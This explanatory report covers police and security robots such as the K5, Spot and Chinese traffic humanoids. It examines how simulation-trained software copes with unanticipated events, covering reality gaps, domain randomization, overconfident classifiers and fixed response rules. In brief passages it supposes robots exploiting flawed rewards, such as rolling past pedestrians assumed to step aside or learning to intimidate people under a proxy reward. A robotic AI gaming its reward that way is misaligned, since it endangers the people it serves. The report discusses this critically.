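# How police and security robots trained in simulation respond to situations nobody planned for

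## What these robots do and which parts of them are trained in simulation

Police forces and private security firms use mobile robots to patrol property, inspect dangerous places and direct traffic. These robots roll on wheels, walk on four legs or have a roughly human shape. Engineers developed part of the behaviour of some of them in a simulator, a program that imitates a robot, its sensors and its surroundings. Simulators let engineers train or test software without hardware, so a robot can fall down the stairs thousands of times without being damaged. When a robot on a real street meets something its designers did not plan for, its response depends on which part of its software the event disrupts and whether a person is watching.

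### The machines and who controls them

The K5, from the US company Knightscope, is a wheeled patrol robot for car parks, campuses and walkways. It weighs 420 pounds, moves at up to 3 miles an hour and carries cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights, but no weapon. Staff plan its patrols from a map of the property, according to Knightscope's *How the K5 Robot Patrols Without Human Help*, and it then drives the route itself. Donaldson's trade-magazine profile, *Knightscope K5 robot*, explains that software uses laser and sonar distance sensors, together with motion and wheel sensors, to map the surroundings and locate the robot on that map. Donaldson equates this with "Level 5" autonomy, the car industry's term for driving anywhere in any conditions. That overstates the K5's abilities, since it needs smooth surfaces, ramps no steeper than 20% and temperatures between 0 and 46°C.

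Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* describes seven levels of escalation. Software runs the first three: sensors detect an event, programs sort the alerts and close the routine ones, and machines reposition themselves and play voice warnings. A remote analyst then verifies what remains, a supervisor decides, and guards or police go to the scene. The company concedes that a machine "cannot make the judgment call that matters", but its analysts verify only the events that the software passes to them. Knightscope considers 90% of the alerts from older security systems to be noise and wants its programs to clear that noise before it reaches a person, so a strange event that the software files as routine might never get a human judgment.

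The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal* describes a simpler procedure for a wheeled guard robot on trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal. When the robot detects an unattended bag or a smoker, it alerts a controller, who assesses the scene and sends the nearest guard.

Bomb squads send Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, into places where an officer could be killed. In Portland, an officer drives Spot by remote control, the robot has limited collision avoidance, and the police bureau will not use it on patrol, according to the bureau's *Area Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot*. Seattle's bomb technicians can operate theirs from as far as a mile away to open doors and inspect suspicious devices, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). A remote operator is a person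 who watches or steers a robot from elsewhere and can take over. When the operator of Portland's robot gives a single command to climb stairs, the robot's own software works out the leg movements.

Chinese cities have put humanoid robots on traffic duty, though often only the upper half is humanoid. The T2 in Hangzhou, made by the local firm SUPCON Information, stands 1.88 metres tall, has jointed arms and moves on wheels. SUPCON's Cao Hui said in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), that the robots move between preset positions at junctions without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The robots warn riders without helmets and make traffic gestures in time with the lights, but they have no power to stop anybody. According to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost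 everything except stop you* (2026), the robot sends its record of a violation to a police centre, where a human decides what to do.

Other cities use different mixes of robots. Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) describes a robot in Wuhu, with the badge "Intelligent Police Unit R001", that warns cyclists from a traffic island and moves to a new post on command. It also reports that Chengdu has a team of four-legged, wheeled and humanoid machines. Humanoids have reportedly joined officers on foot patrol in the Bantian area of Shenzhen, where the authorities want them to assist officers, not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*. At the Hangzhou Marathon in November 2026, a humanoid called Hangxing No. 2 patrolled preset routes and broadcast safety advice automatically,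 according to the manufacturer, DEEP Robotics, as cited in Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026). In the United States, the news organisation Proof News found at least 21 security-robot deployments in a decade, fewer than the publicity might suggest, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

### Three layers of software

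The software in the machines above divides roughly into three layers (movement, recognition and the choice of response), and engineers usually build each in a different way. There is no public evidence that any of these robots learned everything it does in a simulator.

Movement covers balance, steps, steering and avoiding obstacles. For legged robots, engineers now often build this layer by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the robot's behaviour towards higher scores. A simulated robot might gain a point for every metre it walks and lose a hundred for a fall. The result is a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A walking policy might take in the tilt of the body and the angles of the joints and put out the next motion of each leg. Wheeled robots need such training much less, since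 a machine on four wheels stays upright without software. Donaldson's account of the K5 mentions mapping and obstacle sensors but no simulator. Neither SUPCON's statements to Reuters nor the police's descriptions explain how the company developed the T2's driving.

Recognition turns camera images and other readings into categories such as "person" or "rider without helmet". Engineers typically train a neural network to do this on a large set of labelled images. Some are photographs, and others are synthetic images drawn by a computer, which the program can label automatically because it has a record of what it drew. Simulation can therefore help train recognition too, without trial and error. The little public information about police models suggests that they were trained on real data. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reports that Hangzhou's development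 team collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 junctions, but not how much of it was used to train the cameras' software. Donaldson mentions machine learning on the K5's cameras without saying what Knightscope trained it on.

A recognition network normally gives each category a confidence score. How reliable that score is depends on its calibration, meaning how closely it matches how often the network is right. A camera that raises 100 intruder alarms at 80% confidence is well calibrated if 80 of them are real intruders, and overconfident if only 50 are. Calibration is separate from accuracy, which SUPCON puts above 95% for the T2's recognition of violations. That figure is an average over many cases and does not show whether the doubtful ones get suitably low scores.

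The last step is choosing a response, and designers mostly write the instructions for this by hand. A response rule ties a detected category or score to one action, such as playing a warning when a person is in a closed zone. In Hangzhou, if a rider ignores three reminders, the system files the evidence and sends it to the police centre, People's Daily reports. The robot's gestures are fixed too, drawn from a stored library of eight kinds of traffic signal that follows the standards of China's Ministry of Public Security. Conversation is the exception, because a large language model, a program trained on text to produce replies, answers pedestrians who ask for directions, and nobody has written those answers in advance.

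The aim at this layer is a proportionate response, one that is as forceful and disruptive as the probability and seriousness of the situation warrant. The Kuala Lumpur robot shows why that is hard to specify. Its operator says it can detect people lying on the ground "who may require assistance or pose a security concern". The same detection could mean a heart attack or a sleeping trespasser. Until somebody finds out more, a quiet question over the loudspeaker, with a guard on the way, would be proportionate to both, while a siren would suit neither.

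The three layers can fail separately. For example, a robot may walk up to a collapsed man without trouble, correctly label him as a person in a closed area, and then play a recorded order to leave. More practice on simulated stairs would not correct that response.

### How Spot's walking controller came to include a learned part

Of the machines described here, Spot has the fullest public account of simulation training. The account comes from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, and covers only walking. The company describes a controller that its engineers first built without reinforcement learning and then partly replaced.

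The older design uses model predictive control, in which software predicts the robot's next states from a mathematical model, finds the best course of action over that short period and acts on it. Spot's software ran dozens of these predictive controllers at once, in less than a millisecond. Each assumed a different sequence of steps and took account of the state of the robot and the ground, including roughness and obstacles. A scoring function then rated the results, and the highest-scoring controller moved the legs.

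Boston Dynamics reports that this gave a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours. However, it says that making so many parallel predictions uses computing power, time and energy. Engineers also had to alter the scoring function by hand whenever Spot fell in a new way, which risked making the robot worse in other situations. As an example of a hard case, the company describes a customer's plant where Spot must step over the rim of a liquid-containment basin onto a floor that may be wet or greasy. Engineers find it difficult to model such a floor exactly, and even more difficult to write down a good strategy for it.

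They therefore used a learned policy for the difficult part and kept predictive control for what it already did well. With the policy, Spot no longer needs to run many predictive controllers in parallel. To train it, the company ran more than a million simulations on a computing cluster, randomly varying stair dimensions, roughness and friction. This method, called domain randomization, aims to make the real world resemble one more variation of the simulation. Training raised a score, called the reward, which was higher when the simulated robot followed its navigation commands without falling or bumping its body against things.

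Testing also began in simulation. Engineers made the scenarios steadily harder, for instance by lowering the friction to find the slipperiest ground Spot could reliably cross. They also checked that the new policy performed no worse in hundreds of scenarios the old controller already handled. Then they moved it to an internal fleet of real robots, which walks more than 2,000 hours a week on various floors and stairs and in imitation weather. When engineers can reproduce a robot's fall in a physics simulator, they add it to the training set or the test set and train again. The company shipped the policy to customers after thousands of hours of running in simulation and on real robots. Boston Dynamics identifies the release as Spot 4.0 in a shorter note.

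The real robots provide few falls to learn from. At a mean of 400 hours between falls, for example, 2,000 hours of walking a week would produce five falls, which helps explain why Boston Dynamics relies on a million simulations. Retraining is also limited to falls that have already happened and that the simulator can reproduce. The company acknowledges the first limit, writing that retraining protects against "failure modes we've already seen". The second depends on the reality gap, the differences between a simulated environment and the real one. If the simulator has no good model of grease, a fall on grease may never get into the training set. The reality gap leads to a performance gap, the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and how well it does in reality. The company says that Spot now falls less often, even on very slick ground, but gives no number to compare with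 the older controller's hundreds of hours between falls.

Portland's announcement describes the robot as "not operated by artificial intelligence". That is fair in that an officer decides where Spot goes, but it is probably wrong about the robot as a whole, because a neural network trained in simulation very likely helps to choose its steps. Boston Dynamics says that existing users get the learned policy through a software update. Portland bought its Spot in November 2024, though the police have not said which software version it runs.

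Less is documented about the walking humanoids. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in a simulator to teach such robots to walk, so Hangxing No. 2 may well depend on it, but DEEP Robotics told Zhang only that the robot has a "high-precision motion control system".

### What "unanticipated" covers

An unfamiliar input (called "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature) is a situation or sensor reading unlike those in the training data. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs receives unfamiliar input the first time it works at night. The term covers at least three kinds of event, which need different remedies.

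The mildest kind of unplanned situation is a familiar condition outside its usual range, such as a floor more slippery than any in the simulator or sunlight too strong for the cameras. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the T2's cameras and radar, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Designers can foresee these problems because they already know about the condition involved. They can make it more extreme in a simulator until the robot fails, as Boston Dynamics does with friction.

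Other unplanned situations are new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a traffic robot with its weekday rules stands beside a marathon course. Its categories for pedestrians, stop lines and red lights all work, but the road is closed and the people in it are runners, so warning each of them would be absurd. Designers cannot list and review every combination, because ten conditions with five settings each already give almost ten million.

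Some events have no category, rule or simulated version in a robot's design. Hangzhou's first robots had a physical form of this problem. Police officials said in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) that the robots worked at fixed angles and watched only one direction at a junction, which left blind spots until an upgrade let them turn. Before the upgrade, the robots received no input about anything that happened behind them.

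For all three, the designer's last resort is a fallback action, such as stopping or calling an operator, which the robot takes when it cannot carry on as planned. Calling an operator requires a working connection. Knightscope's engineers had assumed that established mobile networks would provide one around the clock, but found that carriers had unexpected outages even in large cities. William Santana Li, the company's chief executive, told Donaldson that in the K5's development "everything that wasn't on the whiteboard did happen".

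## What theory says about leaving the simulator

Engineers cannot list everything that might happen to a robot on a street, but they can describe mathematically how a simulator differs from the street and work out when a policy trained in the simulator will succeed on the street. Several research groups have proved such results, under assumptions that often exclude the unplanned events a police force would worry about.

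### Two decision processes and the gaps between them

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator and the real world as two partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent acting on incomplete information. Each has a set of states, which cover everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings, and a set of actions. A transition model, T, gives the probability of each next state after an action. A sensor model, O, gives the readings the robot receives in each state, and a reward function scores each step. The robot cannot observe the state directly. On wet pavement, for example, the state includes the friction under each foot, which the software can only infer from how the legs move.

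The simulated and real processes differ in T and O, which gives two parts of the reality gap:

dynamics gap = average of D( T_sim(next state | s, a), T_real(next state | s, a) )

perception gap = average of D( O_sim(reading | s), O_real(reading | s) )

D measures how much two probability distributions differ. The dynamics gap is the average difference between the simulator's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones, taken over the states s and actions a that occur in the real world. The perception gap is the same kind of average for sensor readings. Because both gaps are averages over real events, a simulator can have a small gap and still be badly wrong about something that happens once a year.

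The performance gap concerns one particular policy, π:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J is the expected return, the average total reward the policy collects over a run, with later rewards weighted less. The vertical bars mean only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that reducing this gap matters more in practice than reducing the reality gap, because nobody can build a perfect simulator and a robust policy does not need one.

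But a robot that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a robot performs well. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by measuring how far the learned policy's real-world return falls below that of the best possible policy. Suppose a patrol robot completes 95% of its rounds in simulation and 90% in reality, and the best possible policy would complete 97% in reality. The robot's performance gap is 5 percentage points, and its shortfall from the best policy is 7.

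### Where a simulated street differs from a real one

Contact with the ground is a major source of the dynamics gap. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within one step. Simulators simplify this to save computing time, for example by modeling contact at single points. They often leave out debris and patchy surfaces, or replace them with simple random noise.

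After training, wear loosens a robot's joints and makes parts vibrate, and temperature affects its motors and sensors. Its battery's voltage drops with load and age, which reduces the force the motors can produce, but simulators rarely include batteries. A robot may therefore push off more weakly late in a cold night shift than it ever did in simulation.

Lighting and sensor noise contribute to the perception gap. Many fast simulators omit lens flare, and simulated depth cameras usually lack the interference that ambient light causes. Real noise depends on the surface, the temperature and the robot's motion, and successive errors tend to be correlated. Many simulators instead add noise of a constant size. A policy that learned to average out independent errors could fail on shiny wet pavement that produces the same wrong distance twenty times in a row.

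Simulated people are cruder still. Aljalbout and colleagues report that engineers typically model humans as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions to the robot, because real behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. They warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about people. If simulated pedestrians always step aside when a robot comes within a metre, training would favour a robot that keeps rolling, since it finishes its rounds sooner and never hits anybody. On a real pavement, that robot might roll into someone who is looking at his phone or refuses to move. This weakness may matter little for a factory arm behind a fence, but it matters for police and security robots because their job is to deal with people.

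### What domain randomization covers

Chen and colleagues express domain randomization, which Boston Dynamics used for Spot's walking policy, as a maximization problem:

π_DR = the policy π with the highest average of V(π, M) over simulators M drawn from U

The settings that designers choose can produce a set of simulators, U. At the start of each training run, the program draws one simulator M from U at random, without revealing its settings to the policy. Training then favours the policy π with the highest expected return V(π, M), averaged over these random draws.

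A policy with memory can do well under these conditions because it can infer the settings as it goes. If the robot's first step slips, the policy can shorten the next one. Chen and colleagues prove that such a policy can come close to the best possible one without any real-world training. In a run of H steps, each worth at most one point, a policy can fall short of the best by at most H points. Under suitable conditions, the shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of H, which, ignoring constants, is around 100 points in a run of 10,000 steps.

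The proof assumes that the real world is a member of U. This is at best approximately true for friction, and it is false for an event that no setting describes. If friction varies from 0.2 to 1.0, the policy practices on wet tiles and dry concrete, but no value of friction corresponds to a child climbing onto the robot's back. That situation never occurs in training, so the policy's response to it does not affect its average return, and training does not select a safe reaction over a dangerous one.

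Randomizing the simulator can prepare a robot for events that nobody planned for, provided they resemble something the designers varied. A robot trained with random pushes could well stay upright when somebody kicks it, since a kick is physically a push. However, good balance does not help the robot decide whether to stop, warn the person or call a guard.

A less obvious assumption is that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, which would make domain randomization useless in the worst case. A robot that has knocked someone down the stairs cannot return to its earlier state, so the proof does not cover the irreversible mistakes that matter most.

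Designers could widen the range, but this makes the problem harder. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a version of Chen and colleagues' result in which the upper limit on the shortfall grows with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling that number multiplies the limit by about eight. The real loss may be much smaller, but a robot whose policy has to suit ice, sand and carpet may walk too cautiously on all three.

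Fickinger and colleagues study the alternative of fitting the range of simulator settings to recordings from the real robot. They prove that with more data, the fitted range narrows towards the true settings, and in the limit only a single simulator remains. This is the right result if the real world has one fixed group of settings that the simulator can represent, as they assume. But a street is dry on some days and icy on others, and recordings from July contain no ice. Their basic proof also requires that the simulator can produce every event in the recordings, so a recording of a child on the robot's back would violate its conditions.

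### How rare encounters can cause most failures

Suppose 97% of a patrol robot's encounters lie inside the range of its training, and it handles 99% of those well. The other 3% lie outside that range, and it handles 40% of them well. These numbers are invented, but they show how an average can mislead. In 10,000 encounters, the results would be:

| Encounters | Number | Handled well | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
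| Inside the trained range | 9,700 | 9,603 | 97 |
| Outside it | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,723 | 277 |

The overall success rate is 97.2%, but about 65% of failures come from the 3% of encounters outside the trained range. A test that used only encounters within that range would show a 99% success rate and miss those failures.

Eliminating nine-tenths of the failures inside the range would prevent 87 failures. Raising success outside the range from 40% to 70% would prevent 90, but only the first change would raise the robot's score in training. The overall success rate also depends on where the robot works. If a street festival raises the share of unfamiliar encounters to 10%, success falls to 93.1% without any change in the robot. The calculation counts every failure equally, whether the robot overlooks a missing helmet or blocks an ambulance.

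### Confident errors far from the training data

The recognition layer has a related problem. A typical image classifier scores each category it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If its categories are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "motorcyclist", it must divide 100% among them even when the camera shows a horse. It could in principle give each category a third, which would at least signal doubt.

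*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network can be almost certain of its answer on inputs far from any training example. The network is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and as an input moves in a straight line through a region, each category's score changes at a constant rate. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, one category's score almost always rises faster than the others, so its lead keeps growing. With two categories, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Far enough out, confidence comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

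A rule such as "call an operator if confidence is below 80%" cannot catch these cases, and Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the confidence scores does not remove the problem. But their theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can move outwards. It also covers only networks made of ReLU and similar units, while many newer networks use smoother ones.

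The effect also appeared on real images. A network trained to recognize ten categories of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures from those categories and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of them. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the animal and vehicle pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by also training the network to give low confidence on images of random noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But on everyday objects from other categories, it stayed at 76%. The second result is more relevant to a patrol robot, because unfamiliar things on a street usually look like familiar ones. For example, a man having a seizure looks more like a man asleep than like random noise.

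### Guarantees for new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, ask what a robot's record in its training environments can prove about environments it has never met. Their method comes from a branch of learning theory whose name abbreviates "probably approximately correct". It sets an upper limit on a policy's expected cost, which could be the probability of a collision:

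expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

N is the number of training environments. The designers choose P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before they see any of these environments. Training changes it to P, and the robot draws its policy from P. KL measures how far P is from P₀. A larger KL raises the limit, since the policy may have adapted to peculiarities of the training environments. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ, so δ = 0.01 means 99% confidence that the training sample was not misleadingly easy.

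Training in more environments tightens the limit, but slowly. At 99% confidence, the square-root term is at least 19.5 percentage points for 100 environments, 6.6 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 10,000. Majumdar and colleagues report somewhat tighter limits from a more exact calculation. They simulated a wheeled robot driving among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. With 100 training environments, they could guarantee an average success rate of at least 82.2%, and the robot averaged about 91.3% in 100,000 new ones. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%, close to the actual rate of about 91.7%.

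They also trained a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone avoided all obstacles in 18 of 20 real flights. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee closely, since a drone with a true success rate of 70% could also achieve 18. The drone's depth readings were still simulated in these flights, so the test largely left out the perception gap. In Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory*, Majumdar says that the group's guarantees range from about 80% to 95%, and that 95% "probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment.

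The main difficulty for a street robot is the assumption that new environments come from the same probability distribution as the training ones. "New" here means a new arrangement of cylinders, drawn by the same procedure. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that can help a robot decide when to ask for help, relies on a similar assumption. This assumption fails on a patrol route if the training streets came from a simulator with cooperative pedestrians, or if somebody studies the robot and tries to confuse it.

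Majumdar and colleagues relax the premise by allowing the new distribution to differ from the old one by a limited amount, again measured by KL. In their test, the cylinders were larger on average than in training. With 5,000 environments, they could still guarantee 80.3% success, and the actual rate was about 91.8%. But someone has to set the limit in advance, and KL is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability in the old one. No finite limit can therefore cover an event that the simulator could never produce, however rare it is.

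If such events make up at most 3% of encounters, they can lower the average success rate by at most three percentage points. But we still wouldn't know how the robot behaves in those encounters, which caused most of the failures in the example above.

### Whether a deployed robot should keep learning

If no training covers everything, the robot could keep learning on the street. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, criticize the usual practice of training a policy and then freezing it. They argue that the world changes after deployment in ways a fixed policy cannot adapt to. Parts wear out, goals change, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. Teenagers might discover, for example, that a patrol robot stops whenever they surround it.

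Behdin and colleagues' best evidence comes from software services. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab updates its policy from users' reactions at least every two hours, and programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often after it began doing this. The ride-hailing company Lyft gained more than $30 million a year in revenue from a matching system that learns as it runs. For robots, they show that a fixed policy fails on a simulated pendulum as the joint rusts, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They cite the reality gap as a further argument for learning after deployment, but don't describe any patrol robot that learns on the job.

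The main objection to letting a robot keep learning after it leaves the simulator is safety. Engineers can test a fixed policy extensively and record where it fails, but once the robot updates its policy, those results apply only to the old one. A PAC-Bayes guarantee also holds for only one particular P and would need to be recalculated after each change. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not safe either, since they degrade or depend on people to intervene. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

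Their reply shows that old test results become less useful even if the robot stays the same, but it does not show how to certify a robot that changes every day. Lyft ran extensive live experiments before it released its system everywhere, but a poor match between driver and passenger wastes a few minutes, while a patrol robot that experiments with how close it can get to people could injure someone. Boston Dynamics compromises by retraining and retesting Spot's policy before each release, so the robot learns more slowly but every version has its own test results.

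Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment. Walking nearly meets this condition, because a robot's sensors can register a fall. Choosing a response does not, because nobody on the street scores whether a warning was proportionate. A substitute reward could make matters worse. If it were higher whenever people left the area, the robot might learn to intimidate them. Even with a perfect reward signal, the robot would have to handle the first situation of a new kind with the policy it already had.

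## Why fixed response rules are predictable but poorly matched to events

A robot that recognizes a scene correctly still has to respond to it, and designers usually set the response in advance with rules. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari's *Regulating Police Robots* describes patrol robots whose software flags predefined events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. A window may be open because of a burglary or because the evening is warm, but a robot with a rule to sound a siren at any open window will do so in either case.

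### The argument and its weak points

The case against fixed rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A response rule receives only a category or a score, not the scene itself.
2. Situations that need different responses can produce the same category or score.
3. The rule gives the same response whenever its input is the same.
4. Therefore, the rule responds identically to situations that need different responses, and its response is wrong for at least some of them.

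Designers choose a fixed response to suit the typical case, so it fits unusual cases poorly. Suppose that of every 100 people in a closed loading yard at night, 95 are taking a shortcut and five are ill, lost or running from somebody. A recorded order to leave would suit the 95 but could harm the other five. Sending an ambulance every time would help some of the five but waste at least 95 trips. Investigators have found mismatches of this kind in driverless-car crashes.

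The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A fixed rule has no disadvantage if everything in a category needs the same response. A robot that stops whenever something touches its bumper does not have to distinguish a child from a litter bin, because it should stop for either one.

Designers can also split a category, for example into people who stand, run or lie down, but only by differences they have thought of. Each new category also needs training examples, and rare situations provide few. Adding a confidence score to the rule is of limited help, because a network can be highly confident about pictures that belong to none of its categories, as Hein and colleagues showed.

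A better option is a rule that brings in more information. When the Kuala Lumpur robot alerts a controller, the controller can assess the scene, so premise 1 no longer limits the response. However, software still determines which events reach the controller.

A learned policy would also be rigid. Once engineers freeze its weights, the numbers that determine its output, the same sequence of sensor readings leads to the same action or the same odds of each action. Even a policy with memory adapts only in ways that training has fixed. It repeats the behaviour that earned reward in training. If the reward were one point per metre of patrol and minus 100 per collision, the robot might roll past a crying child at a distance of 20 centimetres, because under that reward the child is only an obstacle to avoid. A supervisor who reads a written rule can notice that it omits distressed children, but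 the same omission in a policy shows up only if somebody tests for it.

### A patrol alarm in numbers

A hypothetical robot patrols a private site where one person in 200 is a trespasser. Its software raises an alarm for 95% of trespassers and 4% of everyone else. Among 20,000 people, the 100 trespassers set off 95 alarms and the 19,900 others set off 796. Only 95 of the 891 alarms, or 10.7%, are correct. Most alarms are false despite the 95% detection rate because people with a right to be there outnumber trespassers by 199 to 1.

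If an unfamiliar setting, such as a costume party on the site, raises the false-alarm rate to 12%, the robot produces 2,388 false alarms and the share of alarms that are correct falls to 3.8%. The rule "trespasser detected: call a guard" still receives the same category, so the robot calls a guard for every alarm, as before.

Whether it should act depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not acting costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when

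(1 − p) × F < p × M, or, rearranged, p > F / (F + M)

If calling a guard for nothing does 1 unit of harm and missing a trespasser does 9, the threshold for calling is 1/10, or 10%, so a call at 10.7% is barely justified. An armed response frightens and endangers innocent people, so suppose it does 10 units of harm when the alarm is false. If a miss still does 9, the threshold rises to 10/19, about 53%, and an armed response at 10.7% is far from justified. The table gives the total harm from each response to all the alarms from 20,000 people.

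| False-alarm rate | Alarms | Share right | Ignore them | Call a guard | Armed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 891 | 10.7% | 855 | 796 | 7,960 |
| 12% | 2,483 | 3.8% | 855 | 2,388 | 23,880 |

Calling a guard is worthwhile only while the false-alarm rate stays below about 4.3%. If the rate rises above that, a rule that was proportionate when it was installed can become disproportionate, even though nobody has changed it.

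A milder response can be more robust. Suppose a polite question over the loudspeaker causes a loss of 0.1 if the person is innocent and halves the loss if he is a trespasser. If 10.7% of alarms are real, the question's average loss per alarm is 0.57, against 0.89 for sending a guard and 0.96 for doing nothing. At 3.8% it is 0.27, again the lowest of the three. These loss values are invented, and real ones are hard to agree on, partly because the site owner bears the loss from a missed trespasser while an innocent visitor bears much of the loss from a false alarm. The formula also assumes that acting on a real alarm prevents all of the harm, but a guard who arrives late won't prevent all of it.

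### Why good calibration is not enough

The threshold is useful only if the robot's estimate of p is reliable. Engineers often check this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

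Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. If the patrol robot gives every alarm a confidence of 10.7%, the error over its alarms is zero on an ordinary night. At the costume party, the error is nearly 7 percentage points, because the confidence stays at 10.7% while only 3.8% of the alarms are right. Calibration often gets worse in new conditions. If engineers corrected the confidence to 3.8%, a robot with a 10% threshold would stop calling the guard.

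But ECE measures the quality of a probability, and a robot can respond disproportionately even when its probability is perfect. If our robot sent armed officers after every alarm on the ordinary night, its ECE would still be zero, but about nine in ten of those officers would confront an innocent person. The probability also covers only the question the designers chose, so a reliable 80% chance that someone is a trespasser doesn't indicate whether he needs a doctor.

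As with success rates, averaging can hide poor calibration in unusual conditions. For example, 1,000 alarms at 80% confidence might include 950 from ordinary nights and 50 from festival nights. If 779 of the ordinary alarms and 21 of the festival alarms are right, the total is 800 and the calibration looks perfect, even though only 42% of the festival alarms are right.

### Predictable to whom?

An engineer who knows which category the robot has assigned can predict what a rule will do, but a bystander sees only the scene and the robot. Suppose a robot plays a warning whenever its confidence in "intruder" exceeds 80%, and the score for a man waiting at a gate moves back and forth between 79% and 81% as he shifts his weight. The warning starts, stops and starts again, although as far as he can tell nothing has changed. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that changes to an image too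 small for a person to notice can change the category a neural network assigns to it, although the most dramatic examples come from deliberately computed changes.

Designers can reduce the flicker by requiring a category to persist for two seconds before the robot acts, or by setting a lower threshold for ending a warning than for starting one. The two-second delay also slows the response to a real emergency, and neither change helps when the category is consistently wrong. Drawing on the law professor Ryan Calo, Isaacs and colleagues argue more broadly that a robot's behaviour can be difficult or impossible to predict exactly, because it results from the robot's code interacting with other code, the operator's instructions and incoming data. A robot may therefore be hard to predict even when each of its rules is simple.

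Predictability can also be a disadvantage. If a robot always gives three reminders before it files a report, a rider who knows this can ignore the first two without being reported.

### What written rules do well

Police forces still have good reasons to want written rules. Anyone can read a rule such as "three reminders, then file the evidence" and compare it with the robot's log, which isn't possible with millions of network weights. A rider who got only two reminders can then make a specific complaint.

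Rules may also treat people more equally. Isaacs and colleagues cite studies that found American police disproportionately stopped, searched and arrested Black people. They suggest that a robot could stop everyone who commits a given traffic violation, or no one, but add that police would still choose where to send the robots. Two early deployments of the New York police's robot dog were in a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project.

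Equal enforcement can be too harsh. Legislators wrote laws without expecting anyone to enforce them perfectly, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest building in some leeway. For example, a robot might ticket a car in a no-standing zone only after fifteen minutes, or only if the owner is a repeat offender. This helps, but the leeway is another fixed rule, so a driver who stops for sixteen minutes because he is having a stroke still gets a ticket.

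Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves someone to decide that afterwards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make sense for conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case. By this reasoning, a rule suits helmet reminders, which robots give often, and a standard suits unanticipated events, since few people would think it worth drafting a rule for something that may happen once. But a standard needs someone or something to apply it, and on a night patrol that is either a remote operator or the robot's software.

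The US Constitution holds police to a standard of reasonableness when they use force, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that this test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". Courts look at the seriousness of the crime, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. A rule that ties "aggressive person" to one fixed use of force would be the mechanical application that the Court ruled out.

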